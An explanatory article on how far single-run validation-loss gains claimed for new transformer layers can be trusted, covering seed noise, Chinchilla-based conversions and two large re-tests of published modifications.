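# How reliable are single-run validation-loss gains claimed for new neural architectures?

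## What it means to say that a new layer lowers validation loss

Validation loss measures how badly a language model predicts text held out of its training data, so lower is better. Papers that propose a new part for a neural network usually use it as their main evidence. Researchers train a standard model (the baseline) and a second model that differs in a single design change (the modification), then compare the final losses. They often train each model only once because runs are expensive, and the difference in loss is often a few hundredths or thousandths of a unit.

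Whether such a difference in validation loss shows that the new design is better is a question about statistical inference more than about neural networks, but stating it properly still requires some formal concepts.

### A training run and its loss

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that are typically a few characters long, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs a long stream of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside its weight matrices, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The loss is the average penalty per token. For a text of $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ it is

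$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Validation loss is this average computed on held-out text. For example, *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a validation set of 18,523 documents that mixes web pages, books, scientific papers, code, Reddit and Wikipedia.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\ln V$. For a vocabulary of 65,664 tokens that is 11.1 nats, roughly where an untrained model starts. A model with a billion parameters might finish training near 2.53 nats. Its perplexity, $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, would then be 12.55, meaning that the model is in effect choosing between 12.55 equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats reduces perplexity to 12.43 and raises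 the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 7.97 to 8.05 per cent.

Some papers report loss in bits per byte of text instead of nats per token. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) converts between them by dividing the loss in nats per token by $\ln 2$ times the average number of bytes per token. At its figure of about 3.7 bytes per token for an 8,192-token vocabulary, 0.01 nats per token is about 0.004 bits per byte. Bits per byte exists because two tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) can produce different numbers of tokens from the same text, which makes their losses per token incomparable. The unit does not fully solve this problem, since Schaeffer and Koyejo found two published tokenizers, both with 200,000-token vocabularies, that differ by 0.88 bits per byte on models that have learned nothing. Nats per token is enough when the baseline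 and the modified model share a tokenizer.

A run's recipe is everything that defines it apart from the architecture and the seed. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical one. The baseline model has 1.2 billion parameters in 24 layers and trains for 44,000 steps on about 23 billion tokens. The optimiser, the rule that turns error signals into parameter updates, is AdamW. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps (the warm-up) and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Each run takes about sixteen hours on eight accelerators.

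The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed slightly changes the final loss. Seed noise is the standard deviation of the final loss across seeds.

### The layers that papers change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer in terms of a residual stream, in which each token has a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and each layer adds to that vector. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to $x$. A feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately and adds its own result. After the last layer, a final matrix turns $x$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into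 probabilities.

Dozens of additions can leave the vectors with badly scaled values, which makes training unstable, so transformers include normalisation layers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed leaving out the mean:

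$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}.$$

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" found that RMSNorm gave quality comparable to LayerNorm's, with running times 7 to 64 per cent shorter, depending on the model. RMSNorm is now the usual choice in language models, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, drops the statistics altogether. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that trained LayerNorm layers map inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve, and replaced them with such a curve:

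$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

with $\alpha$ a single learned number per layer. The difference shows on a small example. Take the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) and ignore $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$. LayerNorm gives (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), RMSNorm gives (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70), and DyT with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives (0.46, 0.76, 0.91, 1.00). Now multiply the input by ten. LayerNorm and RMSNorm return exactly what they returned before. DyT returns four numbers that all round to 1.00, unless training has made $\alpha$ smaller to compensate.

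Where the normalisation goes matters as well. Write $F$ for an attention or feed-forward sublayer. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises after the addition, and most current models use pre-norm, which normalises the sublayer's input:

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \text{Norm}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\text{Norm}(x)).$$

Pre-norm leaves the residual stream unnormalised, so it needs one more normalisation just before the prediction. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training and pre-norm does not, which is why post-norm needs a warm-up. In their German–English translation test, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimiser scored about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with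 warm-up and 8.45 without. Comparing the two placements without warm-up would therefore have shown a very large gain for pre-norm, much of it due to the training recipe.

QK-norm applies normalisation inside attention. Each token produces a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, and the score of one token's query against another's key is $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of these vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights. If queries and keys grow during training, the scores grow with them, nearly all the weight can land on one token, and training may become unstable. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, replaced the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, times a learned scale. The version now common puts both vectors through RMSNorm first:

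$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{RMSNorm}(q) \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

With the learned factors $\gamma$ set to one, this equals $\sqrt{d_h}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $q$ and $k$. For 128-dimensional vectors, the score cannot exceed about 11.3, however large $q$ and $k$ become.

### From two runs to a better architecture

The usual claim is that a model with modification M finished with a validation loss 0.01 nats below the baseline's when each was trained once under the same recipe. This is a claim about two runs, and there is rarely any reason to doubt it. Readers draw a more general conclusion, that M is a better design and that adding it to another model, with another seed and probably a larger budget, will produce a more capable system.

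*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes passing the input through learned sine and cosine waves before forming queries and keys. It compares this design with standard attention and QK-norm in carefully matched runs at five model sizes. Within each size, all three designs used the same data, data order, number of tokens and initialisation seed, and their parameter counts matched to within 0.033 per cent. At 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.89 for standard attention, 2.90 for QK-norm and 2.86 for the new design. The new design also had the lowest loss at the other four sizes, which is better evidence than a single pair of runs. But each design had one run per size, so the results do not directly measure how much a new seed would change any of these losses.

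Six premises have to hold before the narrow claim supports the general one.

1. The gap exceeds seed noise. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports that its own single-seed comparison had happened to use the seed that most inflated the gap.
2. Nobody picked the result from many. Of the nineteen modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested, six beat the baseline on benchmark accuracy by the usual statistical standard, and two still did after a correction for the number of tests.
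3. Both designs were equally well tuned and correctly implemented. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew training settings at random for models of 4 million parameters, and only 7.9 per cent of the draws came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss.
4. The gap lasts in longer training. Xiong and colleagues saw the loss of pre-norm models fall faster than that of post-norm models, yet the two reached comparable final results.
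5. The gap lasts in larger models. One of the two modifications that survived Zhao and colleagues' correction at 1.2 billion parameters failed to train at all at 3 billion, on each of three seeds.
6. A lower loss means a better model. Lourie and colleagues assume that it does so long as the training data stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues have a counterexample under fixed data, an attention variant whose loss was only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's while its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower.

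The later sections first look at what happened when other researchers retrained published designs, then test these premises in turn. The inference fails if any premise is false, but the consequences differ. If the gap is no larger than the variation between random seeds, the layer may have no effect at all. If the gap fades in larger models, the effect was still real at the size tested, and someone who only wants a small model can still use the layer.

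Papers also claim parity, as Zhu and colleagues do for DyT against RMSNorm. The same premises apply to these claims, because a real increase of 0.01 nats in validation loss is as hard to detect as a decrease of the same size.

### What 0.01 nats is worth

A hundredth of a nat sounds negligible. To judge it, one needs to know what else would buy the same reduction, and scaling laws answer that. A scaling law is a fitted formula for the final loss as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. The most widely used form comes from the Chinchilla study of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models:

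$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of parameters or data removes. The term $A/N^a$ is the loss added by having a finite model, and $B/D^b$ is the loss added by having finite data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in the original fit and refitted the formula to 240 of the runs, obtaining $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $a = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $b = 0.3658$.

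For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens the model term comes to 0.357 and the data term to 0.356, so the predicted loss is 2.530. Suppose a modification lowers the loss by $\Delta$. The baseline could match it by training on $k$ times as many tokens, where $k$ solves $B/(kD)^b = B/D^b - \Delta$, so that

$$k = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta\, D^b}{B}\right)^{-1/b}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.01$, the data term has to drop from 0.3557 to 0.3457, which gives $k = 1.081$. The token-equivalent gain is about 8 per cent, or 1.6 billion extra tokens. Matching the gain with a bigger model instead would take 8.5 per cent more parameters. By the same formula, a gain of 0.001 nats is equivalent to 0.8 per cent more tokens, and a gain of 0.03 nats, the margin of Tao and colleagues' design over standard attention at 7 billion parameters, is equivalent to 27 per cent more.

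These conversions are rough. The constants are specific to one dataset and one tokenizer, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover their data from the colours of a published plot, which gave each loss only to about 0.01. The choice of fit makes little difference at this budget, since Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, unrounded, give 7.7 per cent and the refit gives 8.1. It matters more for longer runs. The data term shrinks as $D$ grows, so matching the same 0.01 nats takes a larger percentage increase in tokens. At 200 billion tokens, the increase is 20 per cent on the refit and 16 per cent on the original. At 2 trillion, well beyond the data behind either fit, it is 57 per cent on the refit and 33 per cent on the original.

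Even the lowest of these numbers is large enough to explain why people publish gains of a hundredth of a nat. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a gain equivalent to 8 per cent more tokens is also equivalent to 8 per cent more compute, on every run that uses the design. If the layer makes each step 8 per cent slower, the extra training time cancels the gain. Small gains can also add up. In Parameter Golf, an open contest in 2026 to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, the record fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte in six weeks. Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed the submissions and found that individual techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1 per cent, and that most looked less useful once they compared only the strong entries with one another.

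The same arithmetic explains why the gains are hard to establish. In the billion-parameter example, 0.01 nats is 0.4 per cent of the total loss, and anything else that helps as much as 8 per cent more data can produce the same gain. Some alternative explanations are easy to exclude. Under the refitted formula, the largest mismatch in parameter count that Tao and colleagues allowed would shift the loss by about 0.00005 nats. A lucky seed, or a learning rate that happens to suit one design better than the other, is much harder to rule out.

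Their results at 7 billion parameters also include a gap of the size in question. QK-norm ended 0.01 nats worse than standard attention on the validation text and 0.01 nats better on the training text. The losses are given to two decimals, so the true gaps could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02 nats.

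## What happened when published modifications were re-tested under one recipe

In two large studies, one in 2021 and one in 2026, each team put many published modifications into a single codebase and trained them under one recipe. In both studies, most of the modifications failed to beat the baseline clearly. If a lower loss in one team's run usually meant a better design, other teams should usually see the gain again when they retrain the design in their own code, so these results are evidence against relying on single-run claims. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the headline figures suggest, because several designs in the 2026 study differ from the published versions.

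### The 2021 study

By 2021, researchers had been proposing changes to the transformer for three years, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They reimplemented more than 40 modifications in Mesh TensorFlow, a codebase whose transformer came from one of the architecture's inventors.

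The baseline had 223 million parameters and followed T5, a model with a 12-layer encoder that reads the input and a 12-layer decoder that writes the output. It learned by filling in gaps in web text, so its losses are not comparable with those of models that predict every next token. The team trained each variant once for 524,288 steps, about 34 billion tokens. They also trained each variant five times for 65,536 steps, an eighth of the full length, to measure how much results varied between runs. They then fine-tuned the fully trained models on language understanding (the SuperGLUE benchmark), summarisation and question answering, and trained each design separately on English–German translation. Where they could, they kept either the parameter count or the computation close to the baseline's.

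The clearest winners were two gated feed-forward layers, GeGLU and SwiGLU. An ordinary feed-forward sublayer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The gated kind computes two products of the input and multiplies them together entry by entry:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = W_2\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_1 x\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

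GeGLU has the same form as SwiGLU but uses a slightly different curve, GELU, in place of SiLU. SwiGLU finished at a loss of 1.789 and GeGLU at 1.792, compared with 1.838 for the baseline, and neither ran slower. RMSNorm reached 1.821 and trained about 5 per cent faster than LayerNorm.

Of the 51 variants in the main table, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, some by only a few thousandths of a nat. Several of the 15 needed more parameters or trained more slowly. The Switch Transformer, which sends each token through one of many feed-forward layers, had the lowest loss but needed 1.1 billion parameters. A mixture of several output softmaxes made training almost 40 per cent slower. The variants that did not beat the baseline included models that shared weights between layers, models that replaced attention with convolutions, and the Universal Transformer, which applies one block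 repeatedly.

Narang and colleagues found that the modifications that helped tended to be minor changes, changes that required more parameters or time, or changes first developed in Mesh TensorFlow, the codebase used for the re-tests. The last group makes architecture papers harder to interpret, because a design that works only in its original codebase may depend on details that nobody wrote down.

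The benchmark gains need to be read with some care because the baseline's own SuperGLUE score is uncertain. It is 71.66 in the main table, but 74.14 in an appendix table for what appears to be the same design, from separate runs with almost the same final loss (1.840). Swish, another activation function, scored 73.77, which is above the first baseline score but below the second.

The team considered five explanations for why so little had worked:

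1. Their codebase was too unusual. They thought this unlikely, since other researchers had produced leading results with it.
2. Their tasks were unusual. They replied that the tasks covered most of what people then did with transformers.
3. The modifications needed their own tuning. They argued that a truly useful change should not depend much on the exact settings, and that if settings were the problem, a few designs should have got lucky with the ones they used.
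4. They had implemented the modifications wrongly. They had asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct.
5. Modifications often do not transfer to other codebases and tasks.

They favoured the fifth explanation. The case against the fourth is weaker than it sounds, because with only six confirmations, the inventors of most of the designs had not checked them.

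They therefore recommended that people who propose a modification try it in several unrelated codebases and on a wide range of tasks. They also recommended keeping hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) fixed as far as possible, or at least measuring how sensitive the gain is to them, and reporting the mean and standard deviation over several runs.

### The 2026 study

By 2026, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, which had done well in the 2021 study, were part of the baseline. Zhao and colleagues started from a Llama-style model that included both and tested 19 modifications. Nearly all of these were absent from the earlier study, though GeGLU is in both. They chose the 19 to cover changes to attention, feed-forward layers, normalisation and residual connections, and did not present them as a random sample. They trained every design at 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens under the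 recipe described earlier, and computation per step stayed within 0.13 per cent of the baseline's.

Their yardstick was benchmark accuracy rather than loss. They averaged each model's scores on 12 tests, including multiple-choice science questions (ARC), common-sense questions (PIQA, HellaSwag) and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Only three configurations had three seeds each: the baseline, QK-norm and Softpick, a replacement for softmax in attention. The other 17 had one run apiece. The baseline averaged 48.29 per cent over its three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. For every other design the team computed

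$$z = \frac{\text{score} - 48.29}{0.21},$$

the number of baseline standard deviations between the design and the baseline. They called anything beyond 2 in either direction significant, and then applied a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests.

The table gives each design's difference from the baseline in percentage points. The last column comes from a follow-up with 3-billion-parameter models.

| Modification | What it changes | 1.2B | z | 3B |
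|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | attention weights can be exactly zero | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | pre-norm for attention, post-norm for feed-forward | +0.67 | +3.2 | diverged |
| QK-norm | normalises queries and keys | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | normalises before and after each sublayer | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | squared activation, no gate | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
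| Selective Attention | some heads mask tokens for other heads | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-norm + GeGLU | combination | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Gated attention + QK-norm | learned gate on each head's output | +0.26 | +1.2 | not run |
| Softmax-Cap | clips attention scores at ±50 | +0.25 | +1.2 | not run |
| Selective + QK-norm | combination | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
| Value-Residual | reuses the first layer's attention values | +0.17 | +0.8 | not run |
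| GeGLU | GELU for SiLU in the gate | +0.05 | +0.2 | not run |
| DenseFormer | learned weighted average over earlier layers | −0.20 | −1.0 | not run |
| Differential attention | subtracts one softmax from another | −0.50 | −2.5 | not run |
| LayerScale | learned scale on each sublayer, starting at 0.0001 | −0.91 | −4.4 | not run |
| Hyper-Connections | several parallel residual streams | −2.03 | −9.8 | diverged |
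| Attention Residuals | learned choice among earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | rescales attention scores with context length | −6.21 | −29.9 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | sigmoid in place of softmax | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

Six designs beat the baseline by more than 2 standard deviations, six lost by more than 2, and seven fell in between. After the correction, Softpick and HybridNorm still beat the baseline and five designs still lost to it. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, so z-scores between 2 and 5 are less reliable than they seem. The evidence is strongest for Softpick, whose three seeds scored 49.22, 49.05 and 49.31, all above the best baseline seed's 48.53.

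The gains are also much smaller than the declines. No design gained a full point at this size, while three dropped by six or more. In validation loss, QK-norm finished only 0.012 nats below the baseline and Softpick only 0.008. To check their main hardware, Zhao and colleagues also retrained the baseline on Nvidia A100 chips with the same code, recipe and data order. This moved the baseline's loss by 0.015 nats, more than either design did, although its benchmark average moved by only 0.01 points.

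It is unclear what the three seeds varied. In describing their noise measurement, the team write that each seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, but in their data appendix they write that the order stayed the same in every run, to isolate the effect of the seed. If the appendix is right, the 0.21 points exclude any variation from reshuffling the data, so the noise estimate is too small and every z-score in the table is too large in magnitude.

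### The same designs at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 of the configurations, including the baseline, at 3 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. Ten finished, including seven designs that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. All seven did so again. Attention Residuals and sigmoid attention, which had scored far below the baseline at the smaller size, again scored below it by similar margins.

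Nine signs out of nine is encouraging, but the nine results are not independent. Each 3B design had one run and was compared with the same single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would raise all seven gains. This may have happened, since the average gain of the seven designs rose from 0.50 points at 1.2B to 1.17 at 3B, and the smallest gain at 3B equals the largest at 1.2B. A modification might really help more in a larger model, but it would be odd for seven unrelated ones to do so at once. Still, the baseline run would have to be about 0.9 points too low to reverse any of the signs. That is more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2B, so the signs are probably right unless runs vary far more at 3B.

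The seven designs ranked differently in the larger models. QK-norm with GeGLU rose from sixth to first, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. The team report a Spearman rank correlation of −0.27, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for the same order, but the scores in their table give −0.43. With only seven designs, neither value is distinguishable from zero, and a ranking based on single runs a few tenths of a point apart was unlikely to be stable. The smaller models gave some indication of whether a design helps, but did not show which of several helpful designs is best.

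Three designs diverged during training, ending in numerical overflow. SSMax did so at step 5,800 and Hyper-Connections at step 18,300, on one seed each. Both had already lost at 1.2B. HybridNorm was one of the two winners to survive the Bonferroni correction, but its runs on all three seeds diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked at step 2,000.

Three failures in such a narrow window rule out an unlucky seed, but not an unsuitable learning rate. HybridNorm uses post-norm in its feed-forward sublayers, and post-norm has been known to depend on warm-up since Xiong and colleagues' experiments. A longer warm-up or a lower peak learning rate might fix the failures, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a retuned recipe could. They established only that HybridNorm does not train at 3B with the settings that suit the baseline.

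### Whether the re-test used the published designs

The main objection to any re-test is that the second team may build the layer differently, in which case a failure may be weak evidence against the original design. The preprint defers the release of its code, but an appendix gives a formula or a description for each design. At least five of these differ from the original papers. The team says it computes the mask for Selective Attention separately in each layer, whereas the original accumulates the mask across layers. The other four include the designs with the best and worst results in the table.

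**Softpick.** Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, turn attention scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into weights by

$$w_i = \frac{\max(e^{z_i}-1,\,0)}{\sum_j |e^{z_j}-1|}.$$

The version in the re-test is

$$w_i = \max\!\left(\text{softmax}(z)_i - \tfrac{1}{n},\ 0\right).$$

The original function and the re-test's version can both give a token a weight of exactly zero, but they compute different weights from the same scores. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the original gives 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0, while the re-test's version gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0. If all four scores are 2, the original gives each token a weight of 0.25, while the re-test's version gives each token zero.

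Zhao and colleagues describe the original Softpick tests as going up to 340 million parameters, but Zuhri and colleagues, who invented Softpick, also trained Softpick and softmax models with 1.8 billion. At 340 million, the two training losses were 0.004 nats apart. At 1.8 billion, Softpick's loss was 0.12 nats worse, and its LAMBADA accuracy was 43.5 per cent against 49.4 for softmax. The only design that passed both of the re-test's filters uses a different formula from the published Softpick, which lost to softmax at a similar size. The re-test's formula may well be a good layer in its own right, but its success does not replicate the published result.

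**Sigmoid attention.** Softmax makes a token's attention weights sum to one. Sigmoid attention instead computes each weight separately, using $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends $\sigma(z - \ln n)$ for a context of $n$ tokens. Zhao and colleagues used $\sigma(z + b)/n$, where $b$ is a learned number that starts at zero.

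For a score near zero, both formulas give small weights of about the same size. They differ greatly when one token's score is high. With the re-test's context of 1,024 tokens, a score of 10 gets a weight of 0.96 from the original formula and 0.00098 from the other. Because the other formula divides by $n$, no weight can exceed 1/1,024. A head that attends strongly to a single token therefore passes on only about a thousandth of that token's content, unless other weights in the model grow enormously to compensate.

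This closely matches the failure, because LAMBADA depends on finding a particular word earlier in the passage, and the model's accuracy on it fell from 42 per cent to almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues blame the lack of normalisation across tokens. But the original lacks it too, and in a 1-billion-parameter model Ramapuram and colleagues measured 59.7 per cent on LAMBADA with sigmoid attention and 58.4 with softmax. At 7 billion parameters, sigmoid scored 66.5 and softmax 67.2. Ramapuram and colleagues had also tried dividing by $n$ in speech recognition, where in one comparison it raised the word error rate from 5.2 to 6.6 per cent.

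*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that carries several copies of the residual stream. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the copies, writes its output back to them with learned weights, and mixes the copies with one another. The re-test kept an ordinary stream and added a second one holding a running average of sublayer outputs. The re-test team state that they left out the learned mixing of layer inputs and the mixing between streams because the shared code gave no access to a sublayer's input.

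The missing parts appear to account for most of the gain from Hyper-Connections. In 1-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, Zhu, Huang and colleagues measured a validation loss of 2.811 for the baseline and 2.781 for Hyper-Connections with four streams. Freezing the mixing weights at their starting values gave a loss of 2.802, reducing the gain from 0.030 nats to 0.009. These differences also seem to come from single runs, so the split is approximate.

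Zhao and colleagues suggest that Hyper-Connections may need much larger models. They mistakenly say the original success was at 671 billion parameters, when the inventors' largest models had 7 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and they list it as a user of Hyper-Connections. That also appears to be wrong, because DeepSeek-V3's published architecture has ordinary residual connections.

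**Attention Residuals.** A pre-norm transformer adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer choose its own weights. Two later papers, *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Depth Memory* (2026), restate the formula in the same way. The input to a sublayer is a weighted average of the earlier outputs $v_i$, with weights

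$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(q \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(q \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)},$$

where $q$ is a learned vector belonging to that sublayer.

Zhao and colleagues report that they checked their code against the original line by line. Yet their formula, unlike the original, divides the score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the vector length. This divisor is about 45 in their model. The size of an AdamW update hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the division should make the scores change about 45 times more slowly, and the layer would stay near a plain average of all earlier outputs for much longer. They also describe one $q$ per layer, where the original has separate ones for attention and feed-forward. Finally, the re-test starts $q$ at random values. According to Raschka, in an article also titled *Attention Residuals*, the original starts it at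 zero so that all earlier outputs count equally at first. This difference is harmless because the division by 45 makes the re-test's weights almost equal at the start anyway.

The result was a validation loss 0.33 nats above the baseline's. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, that is roughly what the baseline would reach on a sixth of the tokens. No other report shows a similar result. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across model sizes, and better scores on every task they evaluated in a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a less resource-intensive version of the method lowered the loss by about 0.017 nats in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the method's use in the 93-layer model Kimi K3. A gain of 0.017 nats would need its own check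 against seed noise, but it is very different from a 0.33-nat increase in loss. The method could conceivably fail only in small models without experts, but a faulty implementation or an unsuitable recipe seems a more likely explanation.

Excluding these five designs and the combination of Selective Attention and QK-norm removes three of the four largest failures, leaving only SSMax, so the study is weak evidence that new designs do serious harm. The finding that few modifications help is less affected. Of the 13 remaining modifications, four beat the baseline by more than 2 standard deviations at 1.2B, but only HybridNorm's gain is still significant after correction for multiple tests. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3B.

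A gain that disappears when competent people rebuild the layer from its description is less useful to everyone else, even if the original measurement was sound. Inventors also run re-tests of this kind whenever they compare their design with a rival's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues rebuilt two earlier designs, AltUp and ResiDual, in their own code, and both did worse than the plain baseline, with losses of 2.827 and 2.825. Doubts about implementation in the 2026 re-test therefore also apply to comparisons like this one.

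### One recipe for all, or a tuned recipe for each

Both teams also gave every design the same settings. Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each method separately would bring back the confound they wanted to remove, because a design that received more tuning attempts would have an advantage unrelated to its merits. A shared recipe also matches how people often use new layers, since they add them to a training setup that already works.

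Narang and colleagues tested the effect of tuning on one architecture, the Universal Transformer. They tried 25 configurations, varying settings specific to that architecture, the learning-rate schedule and the model's width. Only two did better than the first attempt. The best lowered the loss at 65,536 steps from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182.

That experiment is almost as strong as evidence against relying on a shared recipe. Tuning did not make the design competitive, but it changed the loss by 0.135 nats, nearly three times SwiGLU's final advantage over the baseline. If settings can matter that much, testing under a shared recipe can easily give the wrong result for a design whose true effect is a few hundredths of a nat.

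A shared recipe also favours the baseline. People arrived at the standard settings by training standard transformers, so the baseline starts at or near its best, while a modification does so only if it happens to work best with the same settings. This weakens the argument that some designs should have got lucky, because such luck can at most make a modification as well tuned as the baseline. Narang and colleagues made an exception for two initialisation methods, ReZero and Fixup, which they trained with a different optimiser because the standard one did not suit them.

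LayerScale shows how the training recipe can affect a result. It multiplies each sublayer's output by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, so at first the sublayers contribute almost nothing. In the 2026 study, it made results 0.91 points worse, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the factors grew too slowly under their recipe. Ramapuram and colleagues used the same starting value in language models of up to 440 million parameters, but tried learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Their models with ordinary softmax attention benefited slightly from LayerScale. The 2026 study trained only at 0.0003, the bottom of that range, which may explain the difference, but Ramapuram and colleagues also used smaller models and different data.

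Testing under a shared recipe measures the effect of adding a layer and changing nothing else, whereas tuning each design separately, with equal effort, shows which is better when each has the settings it needs. Papers that introduce a new layer are usually meant to support the second kind of conclusion, and doing worse than the baseline under a shared recipe is weak evidence against that conclusion. Beating the baseline under a shared recipe is stronger evidence for the new layer, because the settings were chosen for the baseline. This still assumes that the recipe suits the baseline at the size and length tested, and neither team reports tuning the baseline to check.

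## How much the loss changes when only the random seed changes

Two of the designs that did best in the re-test by Zhao and colleagues lowered the loss by only about 0.01 nats. A drop that small is evidence for the designs only if two runs of the same model with different seeds usually finish less than 0.01 nats apart. Few researchers have trained the same language model several times to measure this seed noise, and their estimates range from about 0.001 to 0.02 nats.

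### Where the variation comes from

The seed can control the initial weights, the data order, and dropout, which some training recipes use to set a randomly chosen share of the model's internal values to zero at every step.

Studies differ in what the seed changes. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models at five sizes with ten seeds each. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the code packed documents into training sequences, so no two runs trained on quite the same sequences. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, varied only the initial weights and the dropout, and gave every run the same data in the same order.

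Two runs with the same seed can also differ, because computers round after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the addition happens first and 1 if the subtraction does. A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads and can combine their results in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*, found that repeated runs of identical code on the same hardware diverged within 50 steps.

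Some setups can avoid this kind of divergence. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas retrained a 163-million-parameter model on a different rented machine of the same type, more than a month after the first run. The weights from the two runs matched bit for bit.

A different type of chip or a new version of the software changes the arithmetic in every step of a run, which adds variation that the seed doesn't control.

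The last source is the validation set. It is a sample, so the loss on it only estimates the loss on all text of that kind. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski used about 250,000 validation tokens for their small runs and a million for their longer ones.

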